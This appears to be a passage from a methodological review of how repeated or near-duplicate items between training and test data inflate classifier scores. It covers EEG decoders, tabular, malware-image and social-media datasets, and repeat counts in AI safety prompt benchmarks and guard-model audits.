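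Apparent scores can also vary because decoders differ in how much they memorise. Suppose these differences are unrelated to how well the decoders handle new pictures. If clean accuracy has a variance of 36 and inflation a variance of 4, the slope is again 0.10. This time, decoders with higher apparent scores really are more inflated on average, but inflation does not increase with accuracy on new pictures.

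A reader who wants to know how much to deduct from a published score needs the regression on apparent accuracy, and mathematical coupling is no objection to that use. Testing whether better decoders have more inflation requires a different comparison.

### Regressing on the average of the two scores

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe a remedy that Oldham had proposed more than 50 years earlier. Instead of comparing the difference between two scores with one of the scores, Oldham compared it with their average. The covariance then becomes

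Cov(A − C, (A + C)/2) = [Var(A) − Var(C)] / 2.

Random error that is equally large in both scores cancels out. In the example with constant inflation, adding an error variance of 4 to the clean scores as well gives both scores a variance of 40, and the slope falls from 0.10 to zero. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which the two scores are unrelated and equally spread. The correlation between the first score and the change is then −0.71, while Oldham's method gives zero.

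Applying the method to the published averages for the 14 decoders does not remove the trend. The table gives the slopes from simple regressions of inflation on three measures of accuracy. These regressions have no offsets, because each decoder contributes only one pair of averages.

| Inflation regressed on | All 14 decoders | Without kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent accuracy | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.28 | 0.35 |
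| Clean accuracy | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The regression on clean accuracy is the hardest test for the claim that inflation grows, because error that makes a clean score too high also makes the inflation too small, which pushes the slope down. The slope is still positive. kNN has a large influence on the fitted line because it scored about 12 points below the next decoder on familiar pictures, but leaving it out makes all three slopes steeper.

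The experiment with made-up categories allows a further check, in which the two quantities are not calculated from any of the same scores. Inflation in that experiment measures how well a decoder memorises pictures when the labels mean nothing. Across the 14 decoders, this inflation has a correlation of about 0.66 with clean accuracy on the real classes, so decoders that did better on new pictures also tended to be better at memorising old ones. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few decoders, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. DeepConvNet was an exception, with about average clean accuracy and the smallest inflation on made-up categories.

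### Differences between people

The spread of scores across the ten people supports the same conclusion. ADCNN's apparent scores had a standard deviation of 8.50 points, compared with 5.43 for its clean scores. The other 13 decoders' apparent scores also varied more than their clean scores. If inflation were the same for everyone, the two spreads would be about equal.

Statisticians disagree about how much such a comparison proves. Goldsmith and colleagues follow Oldham in treating unequal spreads as a sign that the change really depends on the starting value, once other causes, such as a limit on the scale, have been ruled out. Chiolero and colleagues, as well as Fontanari and Santos, object that the spread can also grow when changes vary between individuals without any link to the starting value.

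For the EEG data, the published standard deviations are enough to distinguish these possibilities. Across people, ADCNN's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.43 points and its inflation had one of 3.48. If the two were unrelated, their variances would add, and the apparent scores would have a standard deviation of √(5.43² + 3.48²), or about 6.4 points. The actual figure of 8.50 implies a correlation of about 0.8 between a person's clean accuracy and their inflation. The same calculation gives correlations of 0.2 to 0.7 for 12 of the other decoders and about zero for kNN. Error in the clean scores would lower these correlations, so it cannot explain them. However, they all come from the same ten people, so they are not 13 independent confirmations.

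The growth in this dataset therefore appears to be real, both between decoders and between people, though the reasons may differ. When one person's recordings are clearer, any decoder can probably learn both the class and the particular picture more easily. The regression fits a single slope to both comparisons, but the published standard deviations imply that the slope across people ranges from 0.14 for kNN to 0.38 for ADCNN. The interval of 0.23 to 0.30 is therefore probably too narrow.

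### Easier picture classes had less inflation

When Kilgallen and colleagues compared the six classes of picture, the pattern reversed. The classes that decoders found easier had less inflation.

| Class | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| Human faces | 1.98 |
| Animal faces | 4.55 |
| Natural objects (fruit and vegetables) | 5.81 |
| Animal bodies | 5.94 |
| Human bodies | 6.44 |
| Artificial objects | 7.65 |

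These figures come from a second mixed-effects model, which used class in place of apparent accuracy. The inflation for human faces was significantly lower than for every other class, and 12 of the 15 pairs of classes differed significantly. Kilgallen and colleagues had already noticed in their 2024 experiment that human faces accounted for much of the decoders' success.

A plausible explanation is that photographs of human faces resemble each other more than photographs of assorted objects do. A decoder trained on 11 faces has already learned most of what it needs for the twelfth, so training on that face too adds little. Tools, vehicles and furniture have less in common, so training on the same object that appears in the test helps more.

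Mathematical coupling could also contribute to this result. Kilgallen and colleagues plotted inflation against clean accuracy, and error in clean accuracy produces a negative slope in such a plot. This effect is probably small, because each class average combines 14 decoders, ten people and hundreds of responses per person. A larger limitation is that the study used only six classes of 12 pictures each, so the pattern might differ with other photographs.

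The reversal matters for studies that compare classes, because testing on familiar pictures raises the scores of the hard classes most and so makes the classes look more alike in difficulty than they are. On familiar pictures, LDA classified both artificial and natural objects correctly more often than it confused them with each other, but on unseen pictures it confused them almost as often as it classified them correctly.

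Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found a similar reversal across prediction tasks, with the least inflation in the tasks that were easiest to predict. They used functional brain scans to predict three characteristics of young people and duplicated some of the participants, so that copies could fall on both sides of the split. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values. With the same method and 20% duplication in each task, the correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems (from 0.01 without duplicates), 0.14 for a reasoning test (from 0.30) and 0.04 for age (from 0.80).

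### Why the sign can differ

Inflation equals the share of repeated items times the gap between accuracy on those items and clean accuracy, and this rule can produce both patterns. Let *p* be the share, *M* the accuracy on repeated items and *G* the clean accuracy. For a classifier that gets every repeated item right, *M* is 1 and

inflation = *p*(1 − *G*).

Repetition can only help with items the classifier would otherwise get wrong, and a better classifier has fewer of these. If a fraction *p* of the items are repeats, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers inflation by *p* points and raises apparent accuracy by 1 − *p* points. The slope of inflation against apparent accuracy is therefore −*p*/(1 − *p*), which is −0.25 when a fifth of the items are repeats and −1 when half are.

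If the classifier's clean accuracy stays at 80% but the share of repeated items in the test goes from 10% to 20%, inflation rises from 2 points to 4 and apparent accuracy rises from 82% to 84%. Every extra point of apparent accuracy is a point of inflation, so the slope is +1. This could happen if several groups tested equally good classifiers on datasets with different amounts of duplication, in which case the group with the most duplicates would report the highest accuracy.

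*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) uses a similar formula. The measured score is a weighted average of the score on unique files and a term for the extra copies, which is weighted by the share of extra copies. The formula does not require the model to get every copy right, and real models often get some wrong.

With imperfect memory, inflation is *p*(*M* − *G*). If better classifiers also memorise better, *M* rises along with *G*. With *p* fixed, inflation then grows if *M* rises by more points than *G*, and shrinks if it rises by fewer.

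Larger models seem to gain more from the same repeats. Allamanis trained neural networks of different sizes to predict the next piece of a computer program. The gap between their accuracy with and without duplicated files widened as the networks grew. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports the same tendency for language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters trained on copies of a mathematics test. For any given number of copies, the larger models benefited more. Both experiments varied model size, which is not the same as accuracy, although larger models are usually more accurate.

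The EEG experiment is a case of imperfect memory. Every item in the familiar-picture test shows a picture from the training set, so *p* is 1 and *M* is the apparent accuracy. For each point of *G*, *M* rose by about 1.3 points across decoders, so inflation grew, but by less than a point across picture classes, so inflation shrank. Both results come from the same recordings and the same trained decoders. An inflation slope therefore means little unless one specifies whether the classifier, the person, the difficulty of the task or the share of repeated items varies.

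The level of the scores also matters, because *M* cannot exceed 100%. The EEG decoders averaged between 24% and 43% on unseen pictures, so memorisation could raise their scores substantially. Many safety classifiers score above 95%. If a classifier's apparent accuracy is 96% and a fifth of the test items are repeats, the inflation is at most 1 point, even if the classifier remembers every repeat. The EEG line would predict almost 19 points.

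## Experiments that add or remove duplicates in other kinds of data

Mathematically, the overestimate from repeated items can grow or shrink as accuracy rises, so the direction has to be measured. In the most informative experiments, researchers control the duplicates, either by adding test items to the training set or by removing them and retraining.

### Copying test rows into tabular training data

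In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma trained three kinds of classifier on six real and two synthetic binary classification datasets. For every split, Sharma trained each model twice, once on the ordinary training set and once with exact copies of a fifth of the test rows added, labels included, and evaluated both versions on the same test set. The copies raised AUC by 1.52 points on average, where a point is 0.01 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 2.80). They also made the training set about 7% larger, which could explain a little of the gain.

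The gain was largest on the datasets that were hardest to predict.

| Dataset | Clean AUC | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Affairs | 0.703 | 3.57 |
| Synthetic High-Dim | 0.735 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic Small | 0.849 | 2.57 |
| ANES96 vote | 0.957 | 0.76 |
| Digits | 0.983 | 0.14 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.985 | 0.25 |
| Iris | 0.991 | −0.02 |
| Wine | 0.997 | 0.04 |

The gain also varied by type of model. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, gained 2.55 points, k-nearest neighbours 1.35 and logistic regression 0.65. Sharma does not give clean scores for each type of model, so it is not possible to tell from these figures whether the more accurate models gained more.

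Roth ran a much larger version, with 2,047 datasets and up to six algorithms, and copied test rows into the training data at rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. At the 10% rate, the models that memorise most readily gained about 1.3 to 2.6 points of AUC. Preprocessing errors, such as using test rows to work out how to rescale a column, raised AUC by about 0.1 points at most. Sharma also found average effects close to zero for rescaling and for filling in missing values.

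Roth compares the algorithms by their average inflation divided by its standard deviation across datasets, so a high value means the inflation was both large and consistent. At 10% duplication, this measure was 0.37 for naive Bayes, 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for k-nearest neighbours and 1.11 for single decision trees. The order follows how closely each algorithm can fit individual training rows. A decision tree without a size limit keeps dividing the data until it labels every training row correctly, if it can. XGBoost, which combines many trees of limited size, usually predicts new rows better than a single unlimited tree, but the copies affected it less. Ranking algorithms by how well they memorise therefore need not give the same order as ranking them by how well they predict.

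Roth checked whether inflation depended on the number of rows, the number of columns or the balance between classes, but not whether it depended on clean AUC. A related experiment gives a hint that it might. When Roth duplicated rows of the rarer class before splitting the data, AUC rose by 24.7 points in samples of 50 rows and by 6.9 points in samples of 2,000. Roth's explanation is that a model with plenty of genuine data already predicts well, so the repeated rows add little.

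Simulations in *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) gave a similar result. Korkmaz imitated the effect of having the same patient in training and test data by adding a column with each patient's average outcome. This raised AUC from about 0.50 to about 0.72 when the other columns contained no real information. When they contained some, AUC averaged 0.75 without the added column and rose by only about 0.09 with it.

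### Malware images before and after deduplication

Some security researchers turn the bytes of a malicious program into a greyscale picture and train an image classifier to identify the malware family. Programs in one family share code, so many of the pictures are nearly identical. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten collections of these pictures and retrained classifiers on seven of them.

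They first split each collection at random. Then they kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, split the remaining images, and trained again. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Benchmark | Test images with a near-duplicate in training | Accuracy, random split (%) | Accuracy, deduplicated (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.61 | 99.11 | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
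| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 97.98 | 96.69 | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.40 | 90.28 | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.31 | 92.66 | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.30 | 87.05 | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.73 | 70.28 | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.43 | 52.91 | 10.52 ± 2.23 |

The shares for MaleVis, MalNet-Tiny and Dumpware10 come from the benchmarks' published splits, and the accuracies all come from new splits.

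Scores fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on four benchmarks and by 3.7 points on AndroDex, while the drops on Malimg and Dumpware10 could be due to chance. Larson and Leach attribute the last two results to little or no leakage. That may be right for Dumpware10, but they found that a third of Malimg's test images had a near-duplicate in training. A better explanation for Malimg is that the classifier labels 99% of new images correctly, so memorisation can barely raise its score.

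Deduplication also shrinks the training set, and MaleVis lost 58% of its images. To separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of copied test items, Larson and Leach kept the deduplicated test set and discarded every other image that was a near-duplicate of a test image. They trained one model on a single image from each remaining group of near-duplicates and another on all the remaining images. The second training set had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images but no additional groups. On all five benchmarks that had lost accuracy, the two models scored within 1.3 points of each other, with 90.25% and 90.64% on MaleVis. Losing the extra training images therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, and the drop came from test images that had a copy in the training set.

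In a second check, which required no retraining, Larson and Leach took the models trained on random splits and compared their accuracy on test images with and without a near-duplicate in the training set. The models labelled 94% to 100% of the repeated images correctly. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, accuracy was 22 points higher on repeated images than on new ones, after adjustment for differences in the mix of families. Since 36.2% of the test images were repeated, this implies an inflation of about 8 points, close to the 8.4 points measured by retraining.

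*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) separates the same two effects for models that rate image captions. One design scored 1.69 and 2.48 points higher on two test sets when its training data included samples from them. The whole gain remained in a control model trained with those samples but with the same amount of other data removed. Duplicates did not inflate the scores of another model, DENEB.

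Without such controls, it is hard to tell how much even a large overlap inflates scores. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of scanned documents, found that 35.2% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in training. After Larson and Leach fixed the duplicates, wrong labels and other defects together, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. Correcting the labels may have hidden any drop in scores from removing the duplicates.

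In the malware study, two other deep networks lost about as much accuracy as ResNet-50, but simpler methods lost more. On the five affected benchmarks, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, lost 6.6 to 17.5 points, and a nearest-neighbour method lost 16.8 to 33.8. In the EEG experiment, by contrast, the nearest-neighbour method had the smallest inflation. Matching a test item to its training counterpart is easier when the two are near-identical pictures than when they are separate noisy recordings.

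Whether two items count as duplicates depends on the form in which the model receives them. When Larson and Leach represented the MOTIF programs as lists of measured properties instead of images, only 2.2% were near-duplicates, and removing them did not lower accuracy. In MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of test images matched a training image pixel for pixel, but checking the original program files for exact copies would have found none of these matches, because no two files were identical.

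### Social media posts

Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, studied 20 collections of social media posts, labelled for offensive language, false rumours and similar categories. They fine-tuned BERT-style models, which are small and old by current standards. After a random split, they kept the test set fixed throughout. They removed from the training set every post identical to a test post and retrained the model. In another version, they also removed near-duplicates.

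In one study, duplicates led to overestimated performance on 14 of the 19 collections that could be tested. Most of the differences were small. The median drop in F1 after removing exact copies was 0.5 points, and the drop was statistically significant in five collections.

By far the largest drop was on Twitter 16, a set of 818 posts about rumours. F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9 without exact copies and to 43.0 without near-duplicates. Repetition probably does not explain the whole drop. Removing near-duplicates from the whole collection leaves 740 posts, so at most 156 posts (19%) had a near-duplicate. If those posts were about as hard as the others, memorising them perfectly would have added roughly 9 points of accuracy, but accuracy fell by 13. Mu and colleagues did not control for the smaller training set, and with only about 160 test posts, chance could also have contributed.

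The five collections of offensive language are the closest to the data that safety classifiers use. None of them showed a significant change:

- On WASEEM, F1 fell from 84.2 to 83.0 after the removal of near-duplicates, although deduplicating the whole collection would remove 21% of its posts.
- On FOUNTA, it stayed at 85.9.
- On HateEval'19, it rose from 78.2 to 80.2.

One possible reason for small or negative effects is that some copies have conflicting labels, so a model that has memorized the training copy's label gets the test copy wrong.

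Mu and colleagues also compared five versions of each model, saved at different points in training, and found that deduplication changed their ranking in 17 of 19 collections. But the versions often scored within a point of each other, so retraining on the same data might also have reordered them.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In older work, researchers studied whether reusing the same test set for years had made scores too high. Choosing models by their test scores can inflate those scores even if no test item enters the training data.

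In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, two image collections that had been in heavy use for almost a decade. Accuracy was lower on the new images than on the original test images, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

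More accurate models lost less. For CIFAR-10, the fitted line was

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7,

so each extra point on the old test set went with 0.69 points less of a drop. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. An earlier report on CIFAR-10 alone, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had found the same tendency. On ImageNet, the slope of the line was only 1.11 and the pattern was less regular. The best model lost 10.7 points, the older network AlexNet 12.5, and a still weaker method from before deep learning 11.0.

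Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drops: tuning to the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. The test sets were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause. If tuning had been responsible, later and more accurate models should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they almost restored the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest candidate images. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) also describes these studies as finding no overfitting to the test sets. Roth cites the ImageNet result as evidence that test-set reuse had inflated scores, an explanation that Recht and colleagues rejected.

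These results concern test-set reuse and newly collected images, so they do not measure how much copied items inflate scores. Barz and Denzler (2020), cited by Larson and Leach, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. If those images are about as hard as the rest, even memorizing all of them perfectly would add less than 1 point to any model's score and less than 0.2 points to the best model's, far less than the drops on the new images.

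### Which way the slope runs

Across datasets of varying difficulty, inflation usually falls as the apparent score rises. A simple regression of inflation on apparent score gives a slope of about −0.17 for Sharma's eight datasets and about −0.24 for the seven malware benchmarks. Random error in the apparent scores would push these slopes upward, so it cannot explain the negative values. Their size is plausible, since a model that remembered every copy would have a slope of −0.25 if a fifth of the test items were copied, although this rule is for accuracy and applies only loosely to Sharma's AUC. Across the 19 social media collections, the slope is about −0.07, and only −0.02 without Twitter 16, so those data show no clear trend.

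When different models train on the same data, it is harder to predict whether inflation rises or falls with accuracy. In Roth's experiment, inflation rose with a model's ability to memorise, which need not match its accuracy. On the malware images, LightGBM generally scored below the deep networks, and its scores fell more when duplicates were removed. In the EEG experiment, the more accurate decoders had more inflation. The EEG slope of 0.26 is therefore a poor guide to inflation in other fields.

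A high score can still be considerably inflated. ResNet-50 scored 96.4% on MaleVis, where about half the published test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, and its score fell 6 points after deduplication.

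## Counts of repeated prompts in safety datasets

In the malware and social media experiments, the size of the overestimate depended partly on the share of test items that had a copy in the training data. That share is harder to measure for safety prompts because researchers must first decide when two prompts count as the same. Some widely used safety datasets contain many repeats, and newer datasets often reuse prompts from older ones.

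### Three ways to detect repeats

A check for exact copies misses a repeated prompt if one word differs, so researchers often search for shared word sequences of a fixed length (n-grams). "How long should I boil an egg?" and "How many minutes does an egg need to boil?" make the same request, but the longest sequence they share is "an egg". A search for shared ten-word sequences would miss this pair. It would also miss an exact copy of either question, since both are shorter than ten words.

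Searching for shared ten-word sequences can also miss reworded copies of slightly longer prompts. A 13-word prompt contains four such sequences, and all of them include its fourth to tenth words, so changing any one of those seven words removes every match. Searching for shorter sequences finds more reworded copies, but it also matches unrelated prompts that share a phrase such as "how do I make a".

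Another method compares the sets of words (or short sequences) in two prompts, wherever they occur. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. The egg questions contain 12 different words between them and share four ("how", "boil", "an" and "egg"), so their similarity is 4/12, or 0.33.

Comparing every pair of prompts this way is slow, since 300,000 prompts form about 45 billion pairs. MinHash is faster. A hash function assigns each word an effectively random number, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Each of the 12 different words in the two egg questions is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the questions have the same minimum only if that word is one of the four they share. The chance of a match is therefore 4/12, the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions,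 the share of matches estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 0.04. The computer can then look for prompts with matching numbers instead of comparing all pairs.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two short prompts make the same request.

| Compared with "How long should I boil an egg?" | Same request? | Longest shared sequence | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many minutes does an egg need to boil?" | Yes | 2 words | 0.33 |
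| "How long should I boil a potato?" | No | 5 words | 0.56 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag the potato question but not the paraphrase, while a threshold of 0.3 would flag both. Any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase would also flag the potato question.

Embedding similarity is better suited to finding paraphrases. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), and prompts with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. Researchers compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This method can match "how long" with "how many minutes", and some embedding models can match translations. But two prompts about the same topic can score highly even when they ask for different things. A short request inside a long jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safeguards) may also score low against the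 same request on its own. Scores depend on the embedding model too, so 0.90 from one model may not be equivalent to 0.90 from another.

### Repeats within a dataset

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful instructions that researchers use to test whether attacks can make chat models comply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, who built the later benchmark HarmBench, reportedly found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after merging entries with the same meaning. Their paper, *HarmBench* (2024), surveyed previous evaluations and found that most had fewer than 100 unique behaviours.

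A language model wrote AdvBench's entries, which probably explains the repetition. A model given nearly the same instruction many times tends to repeat the best-known examples of harm. An exact-match check misses these repeats because their wording differs slightly, so a developer can generate many more entries but get few new requests.

The repetition makes a score on AdvBench less precise than 520 entries suggest, even if none of them were in the training data. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so additional versions provide little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise score. For *n* prompts in groups of *k* versions, it is

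effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between results for versions of the same request. Dividing 520 entries by 58 behaviours gives about nine versions each.

| Correlation between versions | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 90% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 104 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 58 | 3.9 points |

Uneven groups reduce precision further. If one behaviour had 100 versions and the other 57 behaviours shared the remaining 420 prompts equally, the 520 prompts would give only as much precision as about 21 independent ones when *ρ* is 1. The score would depend heavily on how the model handled that one behaviour.

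If researchers use such a dataset to train a classifier and split it at random, almost every test prompt will have another version of the same request in the training set. With nine versions of each request and a fifth of the prompts held out, the chance that a test prompt has no other version in training is about three in a million.

Larger collections also contain many repeats. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, medicine and law, and removed near-duplicates from the general safety data they added to its training set. They defined near-duplicates as prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Removing them cut the prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, by 85%, from 42,537 to 6,427, and those from the safety dataset Aegis 2.0 by 28%, from 30,007 to 21,734. Aegis 2.0 includes prompts from HH-RLHF, so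 some of the removed prompts may have been repeats between the two datasets.

BeaverTails repeats prompts by design. It pairs questions with answers written by a language model, and crowdworkers labelled each pair as safe or unsafe. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 labelled pairs in the larger version, but only 99,734 are unique, and these come from 16,851 prompts. On average, each prompt has about six different answers and appears in about 20 labelled pairs. The smaller version has 30,207 pairs from 7,774 prompts, and every prompt has at least three answers.

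If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the rows in the smaller version, a test pair whose question has three answers has a 99% chance of sharing that question with at least one training pair. Ji and colleagues label the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. A classifier that remembers the question therefore learns only how often the question's other answers were unsafe, not the right label for the test pair.

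Splitting the larger version by row would be worse, because it would put identical question-answer pairs on both sides of the split. Even then, a classifier that memorised one crowdworker's safety label for a pair would match another's label for the same pair only about 82% of the time, because the crowdworkers agreed on the label 81.68% of the time.

### Repeats between datasets

A benchmark without internal repeats can still overlap with a classifier's training data. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours for testing attacks on chat models and defences against them. Chao and colleagues note that many earlier datasets contain duplicated entries, and they made sure that each of their own behaviours was distinct. But they took 18 of the 100 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a 2023 competition that preceded it. They wrote the other 55 themselves,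 drawing partly on topics from another paper, so some of those may also resemble earlier requests.

The effect of this overlap is limited. Suppose a guard model trained on AdvBench detects 90% of the harmful prompts that are new to it. Having trained on the 18 prompts that JailbreakBench took from AdvBench would then inflate its detection rate on JailbreakBench by at most 1.8 points. If its training data also included the 27 behaviours from HarmBench and the competition, the limit would be 4.5 points. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would not remove this inflation, because holding out JailbreakBench leaves the original versions of those prompts in the training data.

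Mazeika, Phan and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours on datasets that include AdvBench. They do not allow developers to tune attacks or defences on the 410 test behaviours, or on any that are "semantically identical" to them. A developer who trains a defence on AdvBench could break this rule without copying any HarmBench text, and an exact-match check would not detect it.

SafeRLHF, another dataset for testing classifiers of model responses, comes from a sibling project of BeaverTails and probably draws on the same pool of prompts. Choi and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on responses from several benchmarks, and their results are consistent with shared prompts. BeaverDam, which Ji and colleagues had trained on BeaverTails, had the highest F1 on both BeaverTails (89.9%) and SafeRLHF (72.1%). On HarmBench it reached only 58.4%, while the best classifier reached 86.8%.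 Shared prompts could produce this pattern, but so could similar answers or labelling rules.

Overlap can also arise when researchers make new subsets of a dataset, as they have with BeaverTails. Model immunization aims to train a language model so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples has little effect. An experiment needs harmful data to build the defence, more harmful data to attack it, and questions to test the result. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BeaverTails subsets used for these three purposes in earlier work overlapped, as another group had also pointed out, but does not give the number of shared items.

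That earlier work took its evaluation questions from the official test portion of the smaller BeaverTails and its other data from the training portion. An overlap between them suggests that the official split put answers to the same question in both portions.

The overlaps make the defence look stronger than it is if the defence was trained on the evaluation questions, and weaker if the attack was. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by constructing three separate sets, with 4,972 examples for the defence, 4,986 for the attack and 699 questions for the evaluation. A separation that rules out only shared question-answer pairs is less strict than one that also rules out shared questions with different answers and reworded questions.

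### Two audits that found little overlap

StepGuard is a guard model that checks the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and file systems. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*StepGuard*, 2026) trained it on 7,000 synthetic examples in two stages and tested it on five benchmarks. They measured how similar each test instruction was to its closest match in each stage's training data. On every benchmark, the similarity was below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of the test instructions. They concluded that near-duplicate instructions were unlikely to explain StepGuard's performance.

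Lowering the similarity threshold greatly increases the count. On ATBench, which has 1,000 test cases, 3 instructions had a similarity of at least 0.90 to one of the 4,000 examples from the second training stage, and 239 had a similarity of at least 0.80. StepGuard's accuracy on ATBench was 71.2%. If all 239 were repeats and StepGuard had memorised the right label for each, its clean accuracy would be about 62% and its inflation 9 points. With only 3 repeats, the inflation could not exceed 0.1 points.

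Most of the 239 are probably different requests on similar themes. Within the second-stage training data, the average similarity between an instruction and its nearest neighbour was 0.83, so a similarity of 0.80 is ordinary for such text, unless the training data contain many near-duplicates. StepGuard also judges what an agent did, so memorising the instruction is not enough to determine the label. Still, some reworded copies could fall below 0.90. To find out how many, researchers could measure the similarity of known paraphrases with the same embedding model.

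Descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. On R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, up to 29% of the test cases with tool descriptions had a match in the training data with a similarity of at least 0.90. To test whether this overlap mattered, Zheng and colleagues took the 3,000 examples from the first training stage, removed the 186 that involved a tool very similar to one in the benchmarks, and trained a second model on the rest.

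| Benchmark | Accuracy, all examples (%) | Accuracy, similar tools removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| ATBench | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| R-Judge | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| Average | 79.2 | 80.9 |

Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on one, so the similar tools do not appear to have caused a large overestimate. A small overestimate could have gone unnoticed, because Zheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and their scores differed by 2 to 3 points in both directions. They also left similar instructions in the training data, so the experiment does not test whether those raised the scores.

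Zheng and colleagues also tested the finished StepGuard on 100 human-checked agent recordings from a separate dataset. Its accuracy was 82%, close to its average of 83% on the three benchmarks that judge complete recordings. This result does not suggest that StepGuard depends heavily on memorised benchmark items, although the standard error is almost 4 points and the recordings may differ in difficulty from those in the benchmarks.

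Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, checked whether the training data for Tri-Guard shared word sequences with two test benchmarks. Tri-Guard is a guard model that can tell an agent to proceed, to refuse, or to revise an unsafe plan. The check covered six groups of benchmark text, including task instructions and tool descriptions. Short sequences often matched because they consisted of common words, but no sequence of ten or more words did. The researchers took this as a sign that Tri-Guard had generalised instead of memorising.

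The audit makes long verbatim copies unlikely, but it could not have detected paraphrases, which are the main concern with this training set. Sun and colleagues collected tasks from earlier benchmarks and used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite many of them as longer tasks for agents. If a test task made the same request as one of the originals, the rewriting would probably have removed any ten-word match between them.

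The six groups of text also left out the templates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The training templates came from one benchmark and the test templates from another. If the two sets have similar wording, Tri-Guard could recognise an attack by its template, and a comparison of tasks and tools would not detect this form of source identity.

### Matched pairs with opposite labels

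Near-duplicates usually have the same label, so a classifier that remembers one is more likely to label the other correctly. A matched pair instead contains a harmful prompt and a harmless one that closely follows its topic or wording. JailbreakBench has a harmless behaviour on the same topic for each of its 100 harmful ones. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues included the harmless prompts to test whether models refuse too often, for instance because they react to keywords. XSTest's pairs, such as killing a Python process and killing a person, are closer in wording.

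If a split separates such pairs, memorisation lowers the score. Suppose 20 of 100 test prompts have a counterpart with the opposite label in training. The classifier labels 10 of those 20 correctly, and 80% of the others. The usual formula then gives a negative inflation:

0.2 × (50 − 80) = −6 points.

The effects of ordinary repeats and matched pairs on accuracy can also offset each other. If 10 of 100 test prompts have a same-label copy in training and the classifier gets all of them right, they raise measured accuracy by 2 points. If another 10 have an opposite-label counterpart and it gets half of them right, they lower it by 3. Accuracy falls by only 1 point overall, even though a fifth of the test prompts have a close relative in training. A count of near-duplicates is therefore a poor guide to inflation unless it also records whether the labels agree.

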